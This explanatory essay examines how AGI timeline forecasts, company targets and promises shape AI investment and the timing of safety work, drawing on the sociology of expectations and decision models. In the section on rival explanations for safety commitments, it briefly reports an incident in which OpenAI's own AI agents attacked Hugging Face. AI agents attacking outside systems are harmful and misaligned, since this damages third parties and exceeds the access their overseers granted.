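# How AGI timelines and capability forecasts shape AI investment and safety commitments

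## What AGI timelines are and what depends on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though almost everyone who uses the term defines it slightly differently. An AGI timeline is a predicted date, or a probability distribution over dates, for AI reaching a defined capability. AI companies, their investors and funders of AI safety research all make decisions whose results depend on which timeline is right. It is harder to determine whether the predicted dates change those decisions.

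Suppose an AI company orders chips in November 2026 for delivery in May 2028, and the chips stay useful for some years after that. The company may pay for them out of capital expenditure (capex), its spending on long-lived assets, which in this industry are mostly data centres and chips. Or it may sign a compute commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not it uses the capacity. Either way, it has to guess what AI will be able to do in 2028 and afterwards, because the amount it expects customers to pay depends on that guess as well as on current sales.

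Suppose a company can order chips for $10 billion, and they will be worth $30 billion if a certain capability arrives during their useful life and $6 billion if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it arrives in time, the order is profitable when 30p + 6(1 − p) > 10, or when p is above one in six. So the company can think the capability will probably come too late for these chips and still be right to buy them. A forecast can also slip by several years without changing the order, as long as the chance of arrival within the chips' useful life stays above one in six. Changes in forecasts should therefore affect spending mainly near thresholds like this one.

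### Forecasts, targets and promises

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given time, whether AGI or something well short of it. A target is a date by which an organisation intends to have built something, though the people who set it may privately think they are unlikely to meet it. A promise is made to someone else, who can rely on it and complain if it is not kept. Sociologists of technology use the broader term "expectation" for any publicly circulating statement about a future technology that others can act on, whether or not anyone privately believes it. Forecasts, targets and promises can all be expectations in this sense.

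OpenAI has published two targets for automating its own research: an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the second an internal goal and said that OpenAI might miss it, according to the small news site The Gentle Light.

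OpenAI set that target and also judged whether it had met it. Its later figures, in *Research acceleration* (2026), give some idea of the basis for the claim. OpenAI estimated that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. It is debatable whether a system that completes about a third of these longer tasks counts as a research intern, which is a reason to be careful about treating a company's announcement as settling a forecast.

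Readers can mistake a forecast's single most likely year for its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. Many did so with the best-known AI scenario of recent years, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes month by month how superhuman AI emerges in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the page explaining that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later.

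The most likely year for AGI to arrive can differ from the median year. In another invented forecast, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 43% spread thinly over the decades after. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. AGI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because AGI can't arrive before today and might not arrive for a very long time.

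The authors' own dates also moved while they wrote. Co-author Eli Lifland said in the podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028 and other authors' medians were later still, according to co-author Scott Alexander in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten). An investor who read "2027" as a median was therefore more bullish than its authors. It is also a mistake to read OpenAI's March 2028 goal as a median, because a goal need not come with any probability.

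### Where the dates come from

Company leaders give the most widely heard dates for AGI, and usually the earliest. *AI 2027* noted when it was published that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Forecasting groups build explicit models and publish revisions. The newest revision from the AI Futures Project is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. Surveys ask large numbers of AI researchers for their forecasts, while prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool the guesses of whoever chooses to take part.

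Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of these methods for the policy research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, and find that forecast dates have moved earlier under every method. On Metaculus, for instance, estimates for "weak" and "strong" AGI fell from about fifty years away to about five, counting from 2025. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

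The table gives the latest figures from these sources. Some of the rows are a good deal staler than others.

| Source | Date | Capability | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 |
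| OpenAI | March 2028 (a target) | Automated AI researcher | September 2026 |
| Leaders at frontier laboratories, in the review by Sarma and colleagues | One to four years away | AGI, with no single definition | Early 2026 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, in the same review | 2030s (central estimates) | Differs by question and model | Early 2026 |
| AI researchers in the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, of the group AI Impacts | 2047 (median) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2023 survey |
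| The same researchers | 2116 (median) | Full automation of labour, including its adoption in the economy | 2023 survey |

The last two rows come from the same survey and lie 69 years apart. Part of that gap is reasonable, since a machine may be able to do a job before it takes that job over. But Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording a question about the same capability can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey is also old for this field, since its respondents answered in 2023, before most of the systems people now argue about existed. Their median date for human-level machines was already thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

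It looks doubtful that AGI forecasting methods are independent of one another. Sarma and colleagues, who consider them independent, treat their agreement in direction as a stronger signal than any one method could give. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project counted the confidence of researchers at AI companies as a small piece of evidence for short timelines. Its later models use surveys of Anthropic's staff and AI companies' revenue as inputs. Forecasters also read one another's work, and all of them follow the AI companies, so when several sources move their estimates earlier in the same month, they may be responding to the same news.

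### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its dates often enough to show what a revision consists of, but its forecasts have used several milestones. *AI 2027* used a "superhuman coder", a system that does the job of the best human coder on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The project's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that does the same for the whole research job. Since then, the group has mostly forecast the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because these are different events, readers can infer little about the date of one from the date of another.

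In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Press accounts, including The Gentle Light's, summarized the update as predicting autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The group has since replaced those figures three times.

The first replacement came in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Much of the evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5. He also cut his estimate of the task length an AI must manage with 80% reliability to count as an Automated Coder, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Together,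 the faster doubling and the lower threshold moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier.

In August the dates got slightly earlier again, and the AI Futures Project explained a simple method that shows how a timeline comes out of a handful of guesses. Call the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers the "uplift". An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

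months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These imply a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Changing only the doubling time to 3.5 months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction, moves the date to November 2027. Changing only today's uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, moves it to the spring of 2030. The evidence for both inputs is contested, and these two alternatives give dates more than two years apart.

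The forecasters then adjust their models' results. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the August model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and used 60%. Since August, the forecasters have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. They admitted that they had not thought much about this before, and that some of them had been assuming something different from what their documentation implied. A company planning for regulation should therefore not treat these dates as its own forecast.

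The sharpest change came in November. On 5 November, METR published findings from four of its researchers, who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

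Five days after METR's publication, all the authors were forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post of his that Zvi quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Forecasts have changed, but the public evidence does not yet show whether AI progress has changed as much. The METR result is hard to assess because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative. OpenAI then released richer data on itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked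 out. Should they be?* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, argues from OpenAI's and Google's workplace data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark trend would lead one to expect, and that the gap is growing. Zvi agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly, and they could not firmly explain why their model had been wrong.

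People often say "the forecast was wrong" about three different things in this history. The first is a revision made before the forecast date, as in December 2025. A forecast for 2027 could not yet have failed then, and the later dates came from new evidence and a new model.

A timeline is missed, by contrast, when its date passes without the forecast capability appearing. *AI 2027* has not yet missed on its main claim, though it has had smaller misses. Its section for mid-2026 described the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of computing power. In August the authors graded that section as more of a miss, though the miss was about politics rather than what AI could do.

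An early arrival is a capability that comes before its forecast date. If METR's estimate holds up, the speed-up at Anthropic is an early arrival, because it came sooner than the group's own August model predicted.

The differences matter to anyone who acted on the forecast date. If the forecast is revised early enough, the company in the opening example can still cancel its chip order or shrink the next one, but if the date passes without AGI, it already owns the chips. If AGI arrives early, that may suit the company's investors but leave its safety staff without the safeguards they had planned to finish first.

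### Two causal claims and their rivals

The first claim is that timelines affect investment. If companies and investors had expected the same capability later, they would have spent less, or spent it later. The second claim is that timelines affect safety commitments. Some of these are conditional promises to apply a safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a named capability threshold. Others defer safety work to a later date or capability level, sometimes in the hope that future AI systems will do it.

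The direction of the second effect isn't obvious, because a near date might push a company to hurry its safeguards or might equally persuade it that it has no time for them. Lifland and colleagues concluded that developers should pause or slow down, but they are forecasters and don't have a product to release.

Both claims have competing explanations, and the most serious one for investment is revenue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue about nine months after its release, and the company's total revenue had been growing roughly tenfold a year. A firm with sales like that would be buying chips even if nobody there believed in AGI. Another explanation is competition. A company may match a competitor's chip order because it fears falling behind, regardless of when either expects AGI. Anthropic gave the risk of speeding up other developers as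 its reason for redacting METR's evidence, so this fear clearly exists. Capital may also be cheap. When investors have a lot of money and few better places to put it, building can grow without anyone changing their mind about AI.

Competition is another possible explanation for weaker safety commitments, since a firm worried about its position may promise less. Regulation can also produce promises that look voluntary but are early compliance. State laws and agreements with the White House are slowly shaping requirements for independent audits, as Mother Jones described, and a company that lets auditors in now may be preparing for those requirements.

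Safety work may also increase in response to incidents. Between January and September 2026, the working time that OpenAI documented for safety and alignment research rose by 77%. OpenAI reports that the growth picked up significantly after its response to a July incident in which its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forecasts of shorter timelines may have contributed to the increase, but the break-in is the simpler explanation for its timing.

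A further difficulty is that investment can also influence forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) gives some weight to a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue, in which about $20 billion, growing 4.1 times a year, reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal because it reflects bets by informed people with something to lose. If forecasters shorten their timelines because companies are spending more, timelines and spending will move together even if no company ever reads a forecast. A forecast might also help make itself true by attracting money that brings the capability forward. This is an example of performativity, the power of a statement or model to change the thing it describes.

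A chart showing that capex rose as timelines shortened is therefore weak evidence for either claim. Better evidence would come from periods when forecast AGI dates changed but revenue, competition, interest rates, laws and incidents stayed roughly the same, or from decisions where people recorded the date they were assuming.

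## How statements about the future change what people do now

Sociologists were studying how promises about technology attract money long before the current AI boom, mostly in industrial chemistry and medicine. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that people convert promises into requirements, and much of the later work rests on this claim. He drew on three cases: a single research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. The field is now called the sociology of expectations in science and technology, which is also the title of a journal editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), including van Lente.

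Researchers in the sociology of expectations try not to make forecasts. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this as looking at the future instead of into it. For AGI, this means studying who is predicting that it will arrive in 2027, who is listening, and what the listeners do next, rather than whether the prediction is right. A forecast can matter a great deal in this sense even if it is badly wrong.

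### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle starts with a promise about what a technology will do. The promise attracts money, which creates a protected space, meaning a budget or project that sponsors temporarily shield from the demands they would make of ordinary work. Eventually the sponsors want results, and the promise becomes a requirement that the people who made it must meet. OpenAI's history follows these steps fairly closely.

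OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its 2018 charter named AGI as the goal and defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but gave no date. Following van Lente, Brown and Michael describe promises of this kind as a tacit contract. Such promises aren't legally enforceable, but people start to plan around them.

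OpenAI's founders said at its launch that backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI later reported that the nonprofit had received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI presented the deal as support for building AGI.

OpenAI was unusually explicit about giving its researchers a protected space, where they could train models without having to show that anyone would pay for them. It warned investors in its for-profit arm that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation, and that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It had no commercial product for more than four years, until it began selling developers access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

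The requirement came later than the promise and took a different form. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, points out that results can differ greatly from what was promised, as long as they convince someone to fund another round. OpenAI's automated research "intern" may be an example. It was a narrower goal than AGI and had a date, and the next target was already set when OpenAI announced success. However, a requirement is weak if whoever made the promise can also declare it met.

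OpenAI's early years are the better evidence of how much investment the promise of AGI attracted, because the company had no sales that could explain the money. Even then, Microsoft gained a large customer for its cloud computing business, and might have found that attractive without any talk of AGI. Once OpenAI had revenue, that revenue was a much simpler explanation for new investment than the promise of AGI.

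Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s, new methods of genetic modification seemed likely to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Researchers learned to deal with the immediate form of rejection, but then found other immune barriers. Ten years later, most of the people who had held these hopes considered them naive.

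By then the hopes had already affected decisions. A government regulator told Brown and Michael that the official committee included a transplant surgeon because everyone expected whole-organ transplants, but it had no neurologists or neurosurgeons. Some later interest was in transplanting cells into the nervous system, so the committee's membership reflected an expectation that hadn't come true. This effect is small but clear, and it is easier to trace to an expectation than a billion-dollar investment is.

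The interviewees drew opposite lessons from the disappointment. A kidney surgeon thought stem cells would progress faster because, unlike pig kidneys, they didn't go against basic biology. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles, and said that people looking for money were under pressure to hype. So a failed promise doesn't necessarily make people more careful about the next one, even in the same field. *The role of overpromising in system change*, for example, compares two waves of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, one in the 1970s and another around 2000. In biotechnology, according to *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003), early hopes are more often than not out of proportion to the eventual results.

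Brown and Michael argue that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the technology works, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the losses if it doesn't. On this view, the requirement binds the people who made the promise less tightly than the word "contract" implies, because they can move on to the next speculative field.

One weakness of these interviews as causal evidence is that the people interviewed already knew how xenotransplantation had turned out. Brown and Michael themselves note that people tend to redefine their old expectations to fit what happened. A letter to investors from 1993 would be better evidence of what people expected that year.

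### Forecasts that change their own accuracy

A promise can move money without affecting whether it comes true. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes several kinds of performativity in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a history of financial models. Sometimes people use a model and this doesn't change what happens. Sometimes using it makes the world more like the model, which MacKenzie calls Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. When using it makes the world less like the model, he calls this counterperformativity.

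MacKenzie's main example is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, published in 1973. At first, prices on the new options exchange in Chicago did not fit the formula well. Traders then began carrying sheets of prices calculated from it, buying options that were priced below those values and selling those priced above them, and over several years the fit improved. The fit worsened after the stock market crash of 1987 and stayed worse. MacKenzie suspected that portfolio insurance, a trading strategy based on the same theory, had deepened the crash, though he did not claim to have proved it.

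A forecast can become more accurate because people act on it. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2036 if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster predicts 2030, assuming a lot of computing power that nobody has yet paid for. Investors read the forecast and pay for some of that computing power, and AGI arrives in 2033. The forecast is off by three years, but it would have been off by six if everyone had ignored it. A firm that puts a 2030 AGI date on a slide to justify chips it had already decided to buy is also using a forecast, but the forecast did not change its decision.

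A warning can make its own prediction wrong. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2030 if nobody published a forecast, and a forecaster predicts that date. Alarmed governments restrict the training of large models, and AGI arrives in 2035 instead. Anyone checking the forecast afterwards will count a five-year error, although the forecaster was right about what would have happened if nobody had reacted. A record of hits and misses therefore isn't enough by itself to show which forecasts had influence.

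Could the forecaster allow for the reaction? The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, some public forecast exists that will still be correct after people have responded to it. In the warning example, let F be the published date and suppose the restrictions delay AGI by half the gap between F and 2040:

arrival = 2030 + (2040 − F) ÷ 2

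If the forecaster publishes 2030, AGI arrives in 2035, as before. If the forecaster publishes a date about a third of the way through 2033, the forecast causes a delay of three and a third years and comes true. But to find that date, the forecaster has to know how governments will react, which may be harder to predict than the technology.

The AI Futures Project simplifies its forecasts by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down. If someone did, the forecasts would become impossible to check, though not false.

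These ideas go back to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, a 1948 essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton. It describes a sound bank that fails because a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton's prophecy begins as a false belief and becomes true because people act on it. He called the opposite case a "suicidal" prophecy. MacKenzie's version is broader, since a trader can follow a sheet of prices without believing the theory behind it, and the theory may have been roughly right to begin with.

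Enough frightened depositors can break a bank, but investors' belief in AGI is not enough to build it, however many of them share it. Xenotransplantation had money and confident backers, but human immune systems kept rejecting pig organs. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) treats AI as a "mobilising" concept, one that people use to try to bring about the future it describes, but the attempt can fail. A forecast can at most bring forward the part of the work that money can buy. That could be a lot if the main obstacle is computing power, but very little if it is an idea nobody has had yet.

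### Why investors act on stories they can't check

The chip buyer in the earlier example needed a probability that the capability would arrive in time. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but the buyer has no past AGIs to count. A buyer who waits for better evidence may also lose their place in the queue.

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German economic sociologist Jens Beckert argues that investors normally can't calculate the odds, so they rely on "fictional expectations", imagined accounts of how the future will go. They act as if these accounts were true, much as a reader goes along with the events of a novel, but they also commit money on that basis. Beckert calls the expectations fictional because nobody can check them when the decision has to be made, though they may turn out to be correct.

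Works of fiction have occasionally had the same effect. Audétat gives the example of H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which imagines a war fought with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the early 1930s, and it encouraged him in the research that led him to warn that such a weapon could be built.

Investors want the same story about AI partly because they often hope to sell their shares. The price they can get depends on what the next buyer believes, which depends on the story then in circulation. Even an investor who privately expects AGI in 2050 may therefore profit by buying shares before others hear forecasts of 2028. Fund managers also have to explain their losses, which is easier when everyone else made the same bet.

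Audétat adds that a promise becomes more compelling to funders as it becomes more popular, and he counts fearful attention as popularity. He draws on Ulrike Felt's comparison of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors in the late 1980s. The discovery came from an IBM laboratory in Zurich, yet Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers kept mostly to technical detail, while American ones wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan. American physicists were short of money and could use the coverage to negotiate for more. The comparison is useful because it shows the same physics being covered differently, but it doesn't establish the point that matters most here, that the stories brought American laboratories more money.

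Beckert's argument is strongest when investors have almost nothing else to rely on, but they can usually pay in instalments, spread their money across several investments or ask to see sales figures. The chip buyer only needs to judge whether the probability is above one in six. If every reasonable estimate lies between 30% and 80%, a more convincing story would not change the order.

### Does AI have a certainty trough?

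If confidence attracts money, it helps to know who is confident. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is MacKenzie's study of how engineers and officials judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. He found that the most certain people were committed to the programme but not involved in producing the accuracy figures. The people who built and tested guidance systems knew how many assumptions went into those figures, and doubted them. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or preferred a rival weapon also had doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed group sits in a dip between the other two. MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

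Brown and Michael found a similar but more complicated pattern in xenotransplantation. Scientists who were cautious in the laboratory made strong claims when they were raising money. Brown and Michael's explanation is that scientists acting as entrepreneurs also become users of their own research, and so join the other users in the trough of low uncertainty. The trough also shrank over time, as the disappointments reached people further from the work.

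The gap between the dates given by AI company heads and by AI researchers is very weak evidence that the trough applies to AI. The company heads, who raise the money, give much earlier dates than the researchers in the 2023 survey, but most of those researchers had no part in building the leading models. More importantly, the trough is about how certain people are, not how early their dates are. A forecaster with a median of 2028 who wouldn't be shocked by 2045 is less certain than one who insists on 2040, give or take two years.

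Other evidence points against the trough. It implies that researchers at AI companies should be full of doubt because they are closest to the work, yet they are the confident insiders whose views the AI Futures Project took into account. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to take such jobs. Many of these researchers also own shares in their employers, which puts them in both of Brown and Michael's roles. Or they may know something outsiders don't. The trough gives no way to distinguish these explanations.

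The outsiders don't fit MacKenzie's pattern well either. The missile opponents he studied doubted that the missiles were as accurate as claimed. Some opponents of AGI development also doubt that it will work, but others oppose it because they expect it to work soon. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now gives some of the earliest AGI dates of any forecaster.

A deeper mismatch may be that missile engineers had test data on their missiles, whereas nobody has test data on AGI, so it isn't clear that anyone is close to the relevant facts. On present evidence, the certainty trough seems to describe AI's builders and critics poorly, but it could still be right about investors and customers. Finding out would require asking all of these groups about the same capability and comparing the ranges of their answers as well as the medians.

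### What would count against the theory

The sociology of expectations explains why people pay for technologies before anyone has shown that they work, which a simple picture of investment leaves puzzling. But it can also explain every other outcome. If a company delivers, it has met the requirement its promise created. If it doesn't deliver and investors keep paying, they have postponed the requirement. If investors refuse to pay in the first place, they never accepted the promise.

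Audétat concedes much of this. He notes that some promises produced results but lost their funding after a round or two because venture capitalists weren't interested. Other technologies keep receiving money without the promised breakthroughs, as if the obligation to deliver could be postponed forever. He concludes that finance and popularity also matter. They probably do, but each added factor makes past cases easier to explain without helping to predict the next one.

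Brown and Michael notice a circularity in how people talk about hype. If high hopes are the sign that a technology is young, its youth can't also explain the high hopes. They instead expect the most revolutionary promises where both the work and the relationships around it are new, and more planning and administration where both have settled down. This gives a rough prediction that AI companies should make fewer revolutionary promises and talk more about planning and administration as they acquire regular customers and suppliers. OpenAI has plenty of both and is still announcing an automated researcher for 2028. Perhaps that counts against the prediction, or perhaps automating research is new enough to start the process again, and the theory hasn't yet been tested because it allows both answers.

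To test it, researchers would have to write down in advance which promise they mean, who accepted it, and what its makers stand to lose by a given date. Several observations would then be awkward for the theory:

- Two companies with similar technology and sales announce very different AGI dates, and investors treat them alike.
- Spending rises first, and the bold forecasts appear only afterwards, when managers need to justify it.
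- A company misses a dated promise, offers neither results nor a new promise, and loses no money, staff or credibility.
- Forecast dates move by several years while revenue and competition stay the same, and orders for chips don't change.

The last is the most informative and the hardest to find, partly because competition may also produce the forecasts. Brown and Michael, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, suggest that crowded markets push companies to compete over a more and more distant future. If so, fierce rivalry would produce both forecasts of early AGI and large chip orders, even if neither caused the other.

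When critics object that sensible investors discount hype, defenders of the theory usually reply that investors can discount a forecast heavily and still use it to coordinate. Imagine that a company can spend $1 billion to have a new chipmaking machine ready in 2028. It will earn $2.5 billion if its customer's factory is ready by then, and nothing otherwise. It should build the machine if it thinks the factory has more than a 40% chance of being ready. The customer is making the same calculation about the machine. Both can invest without believing a forecast about what chips will do in 2028, as long as each believes the other is working to that date. Companies are more likely to work to the same date if everyone has heard of it.

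Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to about two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps setting out what its factories and suppliers would need to achieve, and by when. The roadmaps marked some targets as having no known manufacturing solution. Companies worked towards them anyway, because a firm that met them late would fall behind its competitors and lose customers.

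A forecast can coordinate an industry even when no one is sure of it, as Moore's law did, but AGI timelines are less suited to that role. Chip companies could check Moore's law every couple of years by counting components, and customers paid for each improvement, so a disappointing year didn't put the whole enterprise in doubt. Shrinking transistors also made chips faster and cheaper, so it would have been worth doing without the forecast. AGI has no agreed unit to count, and its forecasters disagree by decades, which makes it hard for a chip supplier and a power company to plan for the same date.

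If a published date can influence investors who don't believe it, then a survey finding that investors don't believe in AGI by 2028 is no evidence against the influence of the 2028 date. Evidence for or against that influence would have to come from what companies order. If companies are coordinating on a published date, their delivery dates should cluster around it, and when the date moves, chipmakers, data centre builders and power companies should change their plans at about the same time.

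## Models of whether to do safety work now or later

AI companies and funders have to decide when to do safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If AGI is twenty years away, researchers who start now may study the wrong kind of system, but if it is two years away, those who wait may finish too late.

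Several researchers have built formal models of whether to do safety work now or later. These models can show how much a sensible funder or company should change its plans when a forecast date moves, but not whether any real funder or company does so.

### What waiting has to be worth

The philosopher Toby Ord made the case for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, partly because later researchers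 would have better tools.

In the meantime, Ord recommended training, recruitment and checking that the field was heading in the right direction, because the benefits of these last. He guessed that an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also gave one reason to start the research itself early. Some problems have stages that people must finish in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding staff at the end doesn't help much. He was least certain about this point, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

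This advice depended on Ord's forecast that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the date. Let a unit of safety work count as 1 if someone does it now and as m if someone does it in three years, where m reflects better knowledge and better tools. The later work counts only if AGI hasn't arrived first. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the work is still in time with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. Waiting pays only if

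m × 0.51 > 1

so m has to exceed about 1.95. If the yearly chance is 5%, the work is in time with probability 0.86, and m only has to exceed about 1.17. A 20% yearly chance corresponds to a median AGI date about three years away, and a 5% chance to one about thirteen and a half years away.

At a 5% yearly chance, m has to exceed about 4.7 to justify a thirty-year wait, so Ord's tenfold gain easily justifies waiting. At a 20% yearly chance, m would have to exceed 800, and a tenfold gain falls far short. Two people who agree about nearsightedness can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about the date.

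The calculation leaves out several things, most of which weaken the case for waiting. It treats m as independent of when AGI arrives, although much of the expected gain comes from AI that can help with research. If AI becomes a very good researcher within three years, AGI is also more likely to have arrived by then. The cases in which there is still time will tend to be those in which AI has progressed less than hoped and so helps less with research. A planner should use the value of m in those cases, which may be well below their first estimate.

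Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI also makes it easy to overlook that longer projects have to start sooner. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive in exactly four years, a six-month project could wait three years, but a two-year project couldn't. And the calculation doesn't count how early work can improve later work or prevent harm from the systems that companies release before AGI.

The calculation assumes that safety work is useless once AGI exists, but a developer might build AGI and then hold it back while researchers study it, which would strengthen the case for waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds that, for many settings of his models, the best strategy is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He counts the interests of people who would die without the benefits of superintelligence, so delay does more harm in his models.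 If there is an even chance that such a pause happens and works, the probability that the later work is in time rises from 0.51 to 0.76, and m only has to exceed 1.32. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Why an unlikely early date can still deserve work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many people will have the chance to work on AI that arrives in fifty years. Less total work will therefore go into preparing for AI that arrives soon, and an extra year of research usually achieves more when fewer people have already worked on the problem.

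He compared two scenarios. In the "soon" scenario, roughly human-level AI arrived within twenty years, and in the "later" scenario it arrived in the fifty years after that. His first model measures the direct value of research:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (pₛ ÷ pₗ) × (nₛ ÷ nₗ) × (rₗ ÷ rₛ)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because Cotton-Barratt assumes that, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more researcher-year then makes ten times as much difference to a problem that will get 100 researcher-years as to one that will get 1,000.

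He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon scenario, and that the later problem would get ten times as much work. Multiplied together, these estimates make work on the soon scenario about 3.3 times as valuable, though almost everyone thought that scenario much less likely.

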